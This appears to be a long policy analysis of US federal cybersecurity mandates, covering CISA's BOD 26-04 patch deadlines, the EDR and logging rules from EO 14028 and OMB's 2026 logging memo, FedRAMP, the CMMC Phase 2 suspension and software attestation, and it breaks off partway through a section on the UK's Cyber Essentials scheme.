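On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04, citing attackers' use of AI as one reason. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the week before, and CyberScoop reported that CISA linked the directive to the order's priorities. The order was probably not the only reason for the new directive, because CISA had already discussed shorter deadlines with some agencies.

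The new deadlines depend on four yes-or-no questions:

- Can someone outside the agency's network reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would exploiting it give the attacker total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every catalogued software flaw. Agencies have to answer the first themselves, because it depends on where they use the software. The four answers can combine in 16 ways, which Tenable groups into five tiers:

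| Deadline | Flaws in this tier |
|---|---|
| Three days, with a check for intruders | Listed flaws that give total control, wherever the system is |
| Three days | Certain other dangerous combinations, such as an unlisted flaw on an exposed system that attackers can automate to gain total control |
| 14 days | Most other listed flaws and several high-risk unlisted ones |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as a flaw on an internal system that attackers can automate but that gives only partial control |
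| Next scheduled upgrade or rebuild | Flaws that meet none of the four criteria |

The table gives examples for only some tiers, but the directive itself gives the deadline for each combination. An agency may later get more time if it disconnects the system from the internet, or less if CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. Disconnecting a system lets agencies reduce the danger when they can't install a fix within three days. That option would have been useful in 2016 for equipment that agencies had to replace.

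The check for intruders, which CISA calls forensic triage, is new. Agencies need it because a patch closes the way in but doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when a flaw enters the catalog. Within two hours, staff decide whether they need to do the check. Over the rest of the first day, they save evidence that would disappear when a computer is switched off, install the patch and begin containing affected systems. They spend the second day looking for signs of unauthorised access and finish a report by the end of the third. An agency without specialists on call would struggle to keep to this schedule, especially if CISA lists a flaw on a Friday evening.

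### Whether three days is realistic

CISA tested the criteria on data from one large agency. Only 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day category, and about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said postponing work on low-risk flaws should free time for urgent ones.

Postponement may free less time than might be expected from the 60% figure. A flaw qualifies only if it is absent from the catalog and on a system that people outside the agency can't reach. Neither of the old directives set a deadline for such flaws, because BOD 22-01 covered only flaws in the catalog and BOD 19-02 covered only systems that face the internet. Agencies will save time only if they were already fixing these flaws promptly under their own policies or other rules. The 60-day tier also sets deadlines for some internal flaws that neither directive covered.

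Beardsley said on LinkedIn that he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. This is compatible with CISA's 1%. An agency with 500,000 vulnerabilities across its computers would have 5,000 in the urgent category. Those could all come from one flaw that a single update fixes everywhere, or from dozens of flaws that keep staff working to three-day deadlines for much of the year. The result from one agency doesn't show which is true.

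The record under BOD 15-01 partly supports his doubts. In their best year, agencies took a median of six days to close critical flaws on internet-facing systems, twice the new limit, and 13% of those flaws stayed open beyond 30 days. That directive didn't require them to look for intruders as well. Agencies may have better tools now, and a three-day limit on a small group of flaws is easier to meet than one on every critical flaw. Even so, full compliance in the first months seems unlikely.

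Agencies had to begin updating their patching policies immediately and had 60 days to revise their processes. The deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, so nobody can measure compliance with them yet. The 180-day notice period gives agencies time to find out which of their systems outsiders can reach, which they must know to work out the deadline for fixing a flaw.

CISA (2026) also requires agencies to keep allowing its scans and to attest every quarter to the internet addresses and domain names they expose. These measures help it check systems that outsiders can reach. But according to Tenable, some of the three-day deadlines also apply to systems deep inside agency networks. GAO found in 2020 that CISA had no automated way to detect flaws in those systems. If CISA still depends on agencies' own reports for them, it could again declare work complete when some agencies can't show that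 they did it.

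## Requiring multi-factor authentication, endpoint detection and logging across the US government

In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required US civilian agencies to adopt MFA, EDR and better event logging. By August 2023 most large agencies reported EDR on at least 80% of their devices, but few had met any of the logging deadlines. OMB withdrew the logging rules in 2026. The EDR and logging rules came from the same order and applied to the same agencies, so comparing them helps show what speeds up or slows adoption.

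The order followed the SolarWinds attack. SolarWinds makes network management software that many agencies used, and a foreign attacker began breaching its networks in September 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), an audit of how well agencies prepare for incidents. The attacker then used SolarWinds' software updates to get into customers' networks. Several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026).

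### Turning the order into deadlines

The order gave agencies 180 days to adopt MFA. It left OMB to set most of the other details in memoranda, which FISMA requires agencies to follow.

| Control | Document | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Executive Order 14028, May 2021 | Adopt MFA | November 2021 |
| MFA | M-22-09, January 2022 | Phishing-resistant MFA, among other goals | 30 September 2024 |
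| EDR | M-22-01, October 2021 | Find gaps in EDR coverage with CISA's help | No coverage target |
| EDR | M-23-03, December 2022 | EDR on at least 80% of government-issued equipment | 30 September 2023 |
| Logging | M-21-31, August 2021 | Reach tier 1, then tier 2, then tier 3 | 27 August 2022, 27 February 2023 and 27 August 2023 |

M-22-09 made phishing-resistant MFA part of a larger move to zero trust, in which an organisation verifies every attempt to use its systems, even attempts from inside its own network. Zero trust also covers devices, networks, applications and data, so an agency can make progress on it without finishing its MFA rollout.

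OMB's acting director set out the logging rules in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). Tier 1 covered the logs most useful for detecting attacks, tier 2 added the next most useful, and tier 3 the rest. Each tier also included other work, and tier 1 alone had ten requirements, from a standard format for timestamps to a plan for monitoring user behaviour. By tier 3, agencies needed software that could spot suspicious activity on every account. An agency reached a tier only when it and "all of its components" met every requirement.

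### What agencies had achieved

By March 2023, all 23 large civilian agencies that GAO examined had chosen an EDR product and begun to install it. By August, a month before the deadline, 16 of them reported that their product covered at least 80% of their devices.

In the same month, only three of the 23 agencies had reached tier 3 for logging, the level OMB required. Three were at tier 1 and the other 17 were at tier 0, which OMB labelled "not effective". Ten of the agencies that missed the deadline gave GAO no updated date for reaching tier 3, and seven expected to reach it between fiscal years 2024 and 2026.

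The difference between 16 agencies and three exaggerates how far logging lagged behind, because OMB scored the two controls differently. An agency with EDR on 98% of its devices easily met the target, but one agency that had completed 98% of the work for tier 1 logging was still at tier 0. Scoring doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because some agencies were not close to finishing. They needed up to three more years, and one told GAO that it would need more than nine unless it got enough money for contractors.

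The EDR figure also has limits, because agencies reported their own coverage and a device with EDR is safer only if the software responds automatically or someone acts on its warnings. GAO asked 24 agencies, including the Department of Defense, about staffing, and 16 said they needed more people for incident response. Six mentioned unfilled posts in the centres that monitor for attacks.

Progress on MFA is harder to judge because recent public figures measure zero trust as a whole. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reported that Greg Bird, a CISA official, said in November 2026 that 90% of large agencies had begun implementing zero trust by September. Agencies were supposed to have met M-22-09's goals two years earlier, so the share that had begun is little help in judging whether they complied. Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades* reported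 that agencies still had to submit updated plans to the White House five weeks after the 2024 deadline.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that only five of 22 agencies had fully addressed selected federal guidance in their zero trust plans. Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, adds that 13 had fully documented how far their most important systems had progressed, six had partly done so and three had not. The article's headline overstates the finding, because the audit assessed plans rather than adoption, and the quality of an agency's plan may not match the quality of its MFA.

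Even a percentage for MFA needs a clear denominator. Suppose all of an agency's employees use phishing-resistant MFA for email, but 40 of its 200 applications still accept a password alone. The agency could truthfully report that 100% of its staff use MFA, or that 80% of its applications require it. The second figure is more useful to a defender. According to FEDweek, agencies and their inspectors general have complained that some of the government's yearly security metrics don't accurately evaluate security programmes. They wanted metrics that account for risk and agency size.

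### Why EDR spread faster than logging

Agencies can buy EDR as a product and install it device by device. CISA also received $650 million for cybersecurity under the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 and allocated $257 million of it to EDR and to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a programme through which DHS buys and installs monitoring tools for agencies. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2023 included another $73 million to expand EDR.

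OMB gave CISA 180 days, until April 2022, to publish a guide to installing EDR, but the guide came out that December. By then, agencies had less than ten months to reach 80% coverage. Most of those in GAO's audit did so anyway, which suggests that the money and tools mattered more than the guide, or that many agencies already had EDR on much of their equipment. GAO gives no coverage figures from before the order, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

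OMB told CISA to help agencies with logging by sending advisers and publishing assessment tools. Agencies had to find most of the money for storage, software and staff themselves. They could apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, which had received $1 billion but also had to cover other urgent technology projects. When GAO asked about obstacles, 17 agencies cited funding or resource constraints, 17 cited a need for more storage, 12 cited gaps in technology or complicated existing systems, and eight cited staffing.

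One agency was collecting over 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year. To comply, it would have had to collect 70 terabytes a day. Retention made the increase larger still. M-21-31 set a baseline of 12 months in active storage and 18 months in "cold" storage, which is cheaper but slower to search, for designated categories of priority logs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. If one period followed the other and applied to all of this agency's logs, it would eventually have stored 25 times as much data as before:

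(70 / 7) × (30 months / 12 months) = 25

Compression and cheaper storage would reduce the cost, but people would still have to manage and analyse the data. One agency estimated that it would have to triple the team responsible.

Old systems affect both EDR and logging, but they are a bigger problem for logging. An agency could meet the EDR target with a fifth of its devices uncovered, but under M-21-31, one old system that could not produce the required logs was enough to keep a whole department at tier 0.

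The goal for EDR was also easier to understand. A manager can work out how many devices make up 80% and how many installations remain. The logging rules combined dozens of requirements on collection, format, storage, access and analysis. An agency that met most of them got no credit in its score, which made it harder for staff to argue that more money would bring visible progress.

These explanations don't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the controls themselves. Logging would probably have taken longer than EDR under any rule, because it involves many more kinds of systems. But OMB decided how much data agencies had to collect, how long they had to keep it and how to score partial progress, and each decision made logging harder.

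### The agencies that met the logging deadline

The three successful agencies were the Department of Agriculture, the Small Business Administration and the National Science Foundation. The first two credited work they had begun before the memo. Agriculture had been merging its security operations centres, the teams that monitor for attacks, to comply with an OMB memorandum from fiscal year 2018. The Small Business Administration had started to streamline its security services across the agency. The National Science Foundation credited a better licence and close work with the vendor of its monitoring software.

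Even the few successes under M-21-31 were therefore not due to it alone. Agriculture's account suggests that an earlier order to centralise monitoring made M-21-31's requirements achievable. If this is generally true, OMB might have saved time by having agencies centralise their monitoring before expanding their logs. Three cases are too few to establish that, especially since GAO doesn't report how many unsuccessful agencies had done similar work.

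OMB later said that M-21-31 had improved basic logging across agencies, and Federal News Network reported that agencies had made good progress in the amount of data they retained. But in 2023 GAO had recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging rules, and in May 2026, 33 months after the final deadline, GAO still listed all 19 recommendations as open because the agencies had not given it enough evidence to close them. Some agencies may have been close to finishing, since GAO was measuring them against full compliance.

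### The 2026 replacement

On 22 May 2026 OMB replaced M-21-31 with M-26-14. OMB director Vought (2026) wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility to Defend Against* that keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. He also wrote that attackers were using automation and AI to move faster. The new rules prioritize monitoring networks in real time and investigating attacks afterwards.

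The memo gave CISA 90 days to publish a reference architecture, a technical guide to how agencies should organise their logging. CISA released it on 20 August, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*. Agencies then had 90 days, until 18 November, to submit a logging plan. They have 120, 180 and 320 days from the guide's release to reach the first three of four levels:

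| Requirement for each system | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software in a central inventory | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of the inventory with the required logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of baseline logging needs covered by alerts | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
| Months of logs that staff can retrieve | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
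| Months of logs that staff can search at once | None set | None set | 3 | 6 |
| Deadline | 18 December 2026 | 16 February 2027 | 6 July 2027 | None |

Higher levels also require stricter protection of the logs, such as encryption. A system's overall level is the lowest it achieves on any requirement. Agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency with 98% of its systems at level 1 can now show that progress.

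Multiplying the first two percentages in the table gives the share of a system that must be logged. At level 1, an agency needs 70% of a system's equipment and software in its inventory and logs for half of that inventory, which is 35% of the total. The same calculation gives 64% at level 2 and 81% at level 3. The final required level therefore requires about as much coverage as the EDR target did in 2023. To calculate the first percentage, an agency must estimate how much equipment is missing from its inventory.

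Parts of the new model are loosely drafted. Level 1 sets a maximum for alerts but no minimum, so a system with almost no alerts could qualify. The memo's list of minimum requirements also includes keeping logs immediately searchable for six months after their creation. Level 4 requires the same, but agencies only have to reach level 3, which requires three months. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still fall short of the stated minimum.

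Shorter retention saves money but makes slow, hidden attacks harder to investigate. SolarWinds customers began installing the tampered software in spring 2020, and investigators discovered the attack that December, about nine months later. With 12 months of logs, an agency could still have traced the attack to its start. An agency on level 3 could have searched the last three months of logs immediately but would have had to restore older logs from an archive. If an intruder stays hidden for more than a year, the earliest evidence may be gone.

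CISA accepts this trade-off in its guide, warning that long retention is not enough if staff can't search the right data in time, and that keeping everything in expensive storage is often unsustainable. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, describes the central question as whether an agency can use its logs during an attack. If attacks now unfold in minutes or hours, searchable recent logs probably limit the damage more than a large archive would.

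### Design choices for a government-wide rule

Young told agencies to prioritise their high value assets and high-impact systems but gave them no credit for doing so. An agency that had finished all of those systems but no others stayed at tier 0. M-26-14 has a similar weakness, because the percentages that agencies report give every system equal weight. The memo covers all systems run by an agency or by contractors on its behalf, including industrial equipment and internet-connected devices. A separate, earlier deadline for high value assets would give agencies a stronger reason to start with them.

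Deadlines also have to fit the budget calendar. Agencies normally send OMB their budget requests in September, about 13 months before the fiscal year begins. OMB issued M-21-31 at the end of August 2021 and gave agencies until late October to estimate what they lacked. Even if agencies had included those costs in their next request, the money would have arrived in October 2022 at the earliest, after the tier 1 deadline. Agencies told GAO that the two-year schedule made it hard to secure funding.

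OMB has repeated this problem, because all three new deadlines fall in fiscal year 2027 and agencies would normally have drafted their requests for that year months before the memo came out. They will mostly have to use existing money, though the lower storage requirements and the work they did under M-21-31 should help. When a rule requires new spending, OMB could set early deadlines for work that existing staff can do, such as inventories, and tie the expensive stages to the first budget that can fund them.

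Staged targets work best when agencies can tell what counts as finished. M-26-14 doesn't specify what share of an agency's systems must reach a level for the agency to meet the deadline. If every system must reach it, the old all-or-nothing test remains, even though partial progress is now visible. The target may also change, because CISA must review its guide at least once a year. Each time it publishes an update, agencies have 30 days to revise their plans and 120 days to reach level 3 again. Small updates would cause little trouble, but a large one could require agencies to buy new equipment before they can budget for it.

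Shared tools can reduce agencies' costs and the number of specialists each one needs. CISA now offers civilian agencies a free shared platform for storing logs, detecting threats and investigating incidents, according to *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*, a FedScoop commentary that promotes such services. The platform gives logging some of the central support that EDR had from the start, but a fault or breach in it could affect many agencies at once.

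Some of the cost depends on vendors, but the rule applied only to agencies, as with 3DES. Federal News Network reported that in 2024 CISA and Microsoft tested free access to advanced cloud logs with a few agencies and later extended it to all agencies. The tier 3 deadline had passed by then.

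## Admitting only certified suppliers in US federal procurement

Orders to federal agencies don't bind their suppliers, but agencies can refuse to buy from any supplier that lacks a security certificate. Such a rule burdens the government too, since its agencies can't use a product while the supplier waits for approval.

The US government has tried buying only from certified cloud providers, defence contractors and software producers. In 2026 it tightened the requirements for cloud providers, suspended the main part of those for defence contractors and withdrew those for software producers.

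### How a cloud service gets through FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the cloud approval programme, dates from 2011 and is run by the General Services Administration (GSA). Its older route is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue of controls that it uses. A provider goes through four stages:

1. It chooses a baseline, which is a list of controls for services of low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much harm a breach could do.
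2. An accredited independent assessor tests the service against the baseline and writes a report.
3. A sponsoring agency reviews the evidence and accepts the remaining risk. FedRAMP does a final review and lists the service publicly, so that other agencies can rely on the same work.
4. The provider keeps its approval through continuous monitoring, which has mostly meant monthly scans for flaws and a yearly assessment.

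In mid-2024 FedRAMP authorisations took more than a year on average and there was a significant backlog, according to GSA (2025). A year later GSA estimated the time at about five weeks. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) dated the improvement to spring 2025, when the redesigned programme, FedRAMP 20x, was launched. The redesigned assessment can explain little of the improvement, and faster handling of ordinary applications probably mattered more. Only four of the 114 services that FedRAMP had authorised that fiscal year by July came through the 20x pilot, and FedRAMP (2025) reported in June that the older route also took 30 days or less from submission to authorisation.

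Approval times are measured from when a provider submits its finished package, so they exclude the months it may spend building controls, finding a sponsor and going through the assessment. Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x* describes the older process as too slow and expensive for most cloud providers even to attempt. Secureframe sells compliance software, but if it is right, the certification requirement's largest effect is to deter providers from applying, which approval times miss because they cover only the firms that applied.

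FedRAMP authorised 144 services in fiscal year 2025. By July it had authorised 114, already more than double the total for all of 2024. Some of the increase came from old applications. By the end of July, FedRAMP had authorised 118 services that fiscal year, while providers had submitted 69 Rev5 packages, two more than in any previous full year (FedRAMP, 2025). If each package covered one service, at least 45 of the approvals went to applications from earlier years, even after excluding the four pilot authorisations. FedRAMP had cleared the Rev5 backlog by September, so its future output depends more on how many providers apply.

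### What FedRAMP 20x changed

Under FedRAMP 20x, providers supply machine-readable evidence, and automated checks replace much of the written documentation. Providers also no longer need an agency sponsor, so new companies don't have to find an agency willing to back a product that agencies can't yet use.

By September 2025, the pilot had produced 12 initial authorisations from 26 submissions, all at the low level. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says the submissions ranged from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing", and that the largest group came from makers of governance, risk and compliance tools. Those companies know assessments well, so their results may not predict how long a large, complicated service would take.

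The first full approval at a higher level took much longer, about 19 months from the launch of 20x. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November 2026 that the AI company Perplexity had become the first to complete the full process in Class C, which roughly corresponds to the old moderate level. Most of the 19 months went on designing and testing the process, so the figure is a poor guide to how long the next applicant will wait.

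### When a gate helps and when it delays

Requiring certification can raise security in two ways. Some suppliers adopt controls to get the certificate, which shortens the adoption lag. Others already had the controls, so the requirement only helps agencies distinguish them from less secure suppliers. Counts of authorised services don't separate these two groups.

Certification delays matter most when the product waiting for approval is safer than the one an agency already uses. Suppose an agency's current product leads to an average of 0.04 serious breaches a year. A newer one would lead to 0.03, or 0.02 if its maker improved it to get certified. If certification takes a year, the agency expects 0.04 breaches in the first year and 0.02 in the second. Without the certification requirement, it would have switched immediately and expected 0.03 each year. The expected totals are equal after two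 years, and the requirement reduces total breaches only after that. If certification took five weeks, the totals would be equal after ten weeks.

In this example, certification must stay useful for twice as long as the agency waits for it. That is easy for an email system that an agency keeps for a decade. It is harder for products that improve quickly, such as AI tools, because a better version may replace them before the benefits of certification have made up for the delay.

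### Bringing a deadline forward by 176 days

A gate that already exists can spread a new control quickly, because certified suppliers have something to lose. FedRAMP used this power in June 2026, six days after CISA issued BOD 26-04, its order to agencies to fix flaws according to risk. In notice NTC-0014 it moved the deadline for providers to adopt its new vulnerability rules:

| Stage | Old date | New date | Days earlier |
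|---|---|---|---|
| Rules become mandatory | 1 June 2027 | 7 December 2026 | 176 |
| Grace period ends | 1 January 2028 | 7 March 2027 | 300 |

During the grace period, a provider that misses the first date can keep its certificate under a corrective action plan, but every agency will hear about it. FedRAMP says it will revoke the certificates of providers that still don't follow the rules after 7 March.

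FedRAMP could move this fast because the rules already existed. It had proposed them in August 2025, used them in 20x from late that year and run an open trial for Rev5 providers from February to May 2026. The notice mostly moved the date earlier, giving providers 174 days from the day it was issued instead of the 350 they would have had under the old plan.

The new rules replace monthly scanning, which cannot support a three-day deadline because a flaw that becomes public the day after a scan could go unnoticed for four weeks. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. In return, providers may block access to a flaw instead of fully fixing it, provided that attackers can no longer reach it from the internet or exploit it automatically.

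How much earlier a provider adopts the rules depends on what it would otherwise have done. A provider that would have met the original deadline, and meets the new one, adopts them 176 days earlier. One that uses the whole grace period under either timetable adopts them 300 days earlier, and one that had already joined the trial may adopt them no earlier.

FedRAMP's timetable still lists both dates for both sets of rules. Some companies objected that they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days, and FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, answered that such companies should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). In November, providers were still "scrambling" to adopt the rules, according to Doubleday's *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI*. This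 suggests that the deadline is changing providers' behaviour, but that some will miss it.

Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* also reports critics' fear that providers will race to satisfy the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure. The rules require a lot of reporting, but they also set time limits for dealing with flaws, and agencies can check whether providers meet those limits more easily than they can judge a security plan. Comparing how long providers took to fix flaws before and after December would show whether the critics are right.

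### From self-assessment to CMMC

Defence contractors had security duties long before anyone systematically checked whether they met them. A standard contract clause gave them until the end of 2017 to meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive material such as engineering drawings of a weapon part. Contractors mostly assessed their own compliance.

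The Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check this work. It published a first version with five levels in January 2020 and cut these to three in 2021. Level 1 covers basic safeguards for ordinary contract information. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements for CUI, and Level 3 adds more for the most sensitive programmes.

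Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and requires contractors to assess themselves and affirm the result. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have made an assessment by an accredited outside firm a condition of award for contractors handling CUI (Holland & Knight, 2026). DoD had estimated that 93% of organisations with CUI would need this outside assessment, 5% could keep assessing themselves at Level 2, and 2% would need a government assessment at Level 3, according to Secureframe's *CMMC Phase 2 Preparation*.

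On 13 July 2026, DoD suspended CMMC Phase 2, 120 days before it was due to start. In a memo of 3 September, DoD instructed contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessment from contracts and open solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The suspension was still in force on 18 November, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on it.

Contractors must still comply with SP 800-171, which DoD enforces through self-assessments and some government-led assessments, according to Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program*. Contractors that give false assurances can also face claims under the False Claims Act, as in the $13 million settlement described in Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). But almost nine years after the 2017 deadline, most contractors can still win work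 without an outsider having checked their systems.

### Too few assessors, with too little work

Companies that sell CMMC services disagree about what held certification back. CyberSheath counted 83 assessment firms for an estimated 118,000 companies that would need Level 2. At the time, 431 companies had certificates and 104 assessments were under way. CyberSheath calculated that each assessment firm would have to complete about 118 assessments a month before Phase 2 began. This figure exaggerates the immediate problem, because contractors would have needed certificates as they bid for new contracts, not all at once.

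ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* found the opposite problem in 2026. Assessors could have done 1,496 assessments in a month but did only about 120, or 8%. The report attributed this to contractors that weren't ready. Similarly, consultants told Heckmann (2026), in *Consultants Warn of Overconfidence as CMMC Phase 2 Deadline Looms*, that many companies were heading for the deadline unprepared.

Both accounts can be true, because assessors had spare time in 2026 but would still have become a bottleneck once contractors were ready. At 120 assessments a month, certifying 118,000 companies would take about 80 years, and at full capacity it would still take six and a half. A Level 2 certificate lasts three years. In that time, assessors working at full capacity could complete about 54,000 assessments, less than half the number needed to keep every company certified.

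GAO had already found that DoD had not assessed how it would deal with a shortage of private assessors. DoD officials said leaders could issue waivers, but GAO replied that these would not solve the underlying problem and that frequent use could undermine the programme. A waiver also removes the advantage that contractors that paid for an early assessment have over those that waited.

### The case for and against the suspension

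DoD's main argument was cost. It cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. SmartCert, a five-person company, told Congress it had a quote of just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee, for preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the bureaucratic requirements drove small businesses away from defence work.

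The same estimates weaken the case for suspending only the outside assessment. A firm that assesses itself still faces about 65% of the cost faced by a firm that uses an outside assessor. The two groups of firms may differ, so the gap doesn't precisely measure what assessors charge, but it suggests that most of the money goes on meeting and documenting requirements that contractors already had. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* cites similar evidence from Federal News Network, which obtained DoD's summaries of 997 responses to its consultation. Contractors often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect, and some also objected to the price of assessments.

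Davies said that more than half of the respondents favoured pausing CMMC and reforming it to some degree. She also argued that compliance "doesn't equal security" because an assessment covers only one point in time, and that the programme did too little for factory equipment. These are good reasons to change what assessors check, but they don't show that self-assessment would be better, since it also covers only one point in time.

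By contrast, The Cyber AB told DoD that nothing can replace third-party verification, though it accredits the assessors and so has an obvious interest in that answer. Some small contractors who would have to pay for certification also want to keep the standard. SmartCert's chief executive asked DoD to mark CUI more clearly so that fewer companies need certification, and said that the answer was "not to lower the bar".

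Unclear marking can make a modest requirement expensive. If one page in a package of drawings contains CUI, a company may have to secure the whole package and every system that handles it. A Georgia manufacturer told the hearing that it can't separate sensitive details from the drawings it sends to specialists in work such as heat treatment. If those specialists fail to get certified, the defence industry may lose a skill that few firms have.

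The suspension hasn't stopped certification. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey by the assessment firm Redspin, in which 78.2% of contractors were continuing their efforts or already certified, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Only 23.3% of prime contractors, which hold contracts directly with the government, said they were relaxing Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than most. Even so, a large customer can evidently keep requiring certification from its suppliers after the government suspends its own requirement.

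Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that DoD's task force has outlined short- and medium-term steps. The options include clearer marking, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work under other standards and a narrower restart of Phase 2. DoD has approved none of them and has set no new date. Contractors that prepared early saw the deadline removed four months ahead of time, so many may wait longer before spending money to meet the next one.

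### A signed statement from software producers

The government also tried a much less demanding requirement for software suppliers. Under Executive Order 14028, OMB told agencies in September 2022 to obtain a signed attestation from software producers before using their products. Producers had to state that they followed certain secure development practices from a NIST framework. The White House approved the standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*, almost three years after the order.

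OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, after it had been in force for less time than the government took to prepare the form. OMB called the policy "unproven and burdensome" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026) and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and overlooked insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance it needs.

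Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disputes that the form was burdensome. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* he writes that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework anyway and produce the evidence through its normal work. His main complaint was that the form covered only some of the framework's practices. If he is right, the form added little work for producers with mature programmes, but it also changed little about their software. Its value depended on weaker producers improving before they signed, and self-attestation includes no outside test of whether they had.

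Withdrawing a common form can also create more work for sellers. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) warns that an ad hoc approach will create more uncertainty for them. A producer that sells to 20 agencies could once give them all the same statement, but may now have to answer 20 sets of questions. Tailored rules could still improve security if agencies ask harder questions about riskier software, but agencies would need staff who can judge the answers.

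### What a buyer has to decide

A buyer first has to decide how thoroughly to check suppliers. DoD planned an outside assessment for nearly every organisation with CUI, while OMB accepted a signed statement from every software producer. A buyer could instead combine self-assessment with outside audits of a sample. Auditing 5% of DoD's 118,000 companies each year would take 5,900 assessments, or about four months of assessors' 2026 capacity. Contractors wouldn't know whether they were next, so all would have a reason to report honestly. DoD could audit the suppliers with the most sensitive data more often.

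The government should phase in the certification requirement at a pace assessors can handle. Assessors won't hire until contractors book assessments, which contractors put off until they believe the deadline will be enforced. Setting separate deadlines for different groups of suppliers, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm, would give assessors steady work and let the buyer find problems before they affect every supplier. FedRAMP's bottleneck was in its own reviews, so it could fix the problem itself, whereas DoD depends on private assessment firms.

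Buyers can save suppliers a lot of work by accepting each other's certificates. FedRAMP was built for this, and DoD already uses it by requiring contractors that store sensitive defence data in the cloud to choose a service that meets the FedRAMP moderate baseline or its equivalent. Reuse across different standards is harder. Schellman's *CMMC RFI Response* asks DoD to cut "duplicate proof", and the firm knows how much standards overlap because it assesses companies against more than 90 frameworks. Yet none of the participants in the 20x pilot wanted to reuse existing assessments such as SOC 2, a common commercial audit. An old audit report may be of little use to a buyer that wants live technical evidence.

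Finally, a buyer needs to be willing to revoke a certificate. This is easy with a small supplier, but if a supplier runs email for much of the government, agencies would have to replace the service before they could stop using it. If several large providers are still not following the vulnerability rules in March 2027, FedRAMP will have to either disrupt the agencies that use them or leave the rules unenforced. It could prepare by asking agencies now which services they could replace and how long each replacement would take.

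## Certifying small suppliers through the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme

The UK government has required security certificates from some of its suppliers since 2014. Its scheme, Cyber Essentials, requires much less of a firm than CMMC does of an American defence contractor. The UK scheme grew by about a fifth in the year to June 2026, but about 97% of British businesses with employees still don't hold a certificate.

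### How a firm gets certified

Cyber Essentials is meant to stop the most common attacks from the internet, including those by people with little technical skill, according to DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). It covers five kinds of control:

- **Firewalls** block access from the internet to services that don't need it.
- **Secure configuration** means setting up computers with only the services they need.
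- **Security update management** means patching, normally within 14 days.
- **User access control** ties each account to an authorised person and limits what it can reach.
- **Malware protection** stops known malicious software from running.

At the basic level, a firm answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs off the answers, and an assessor reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

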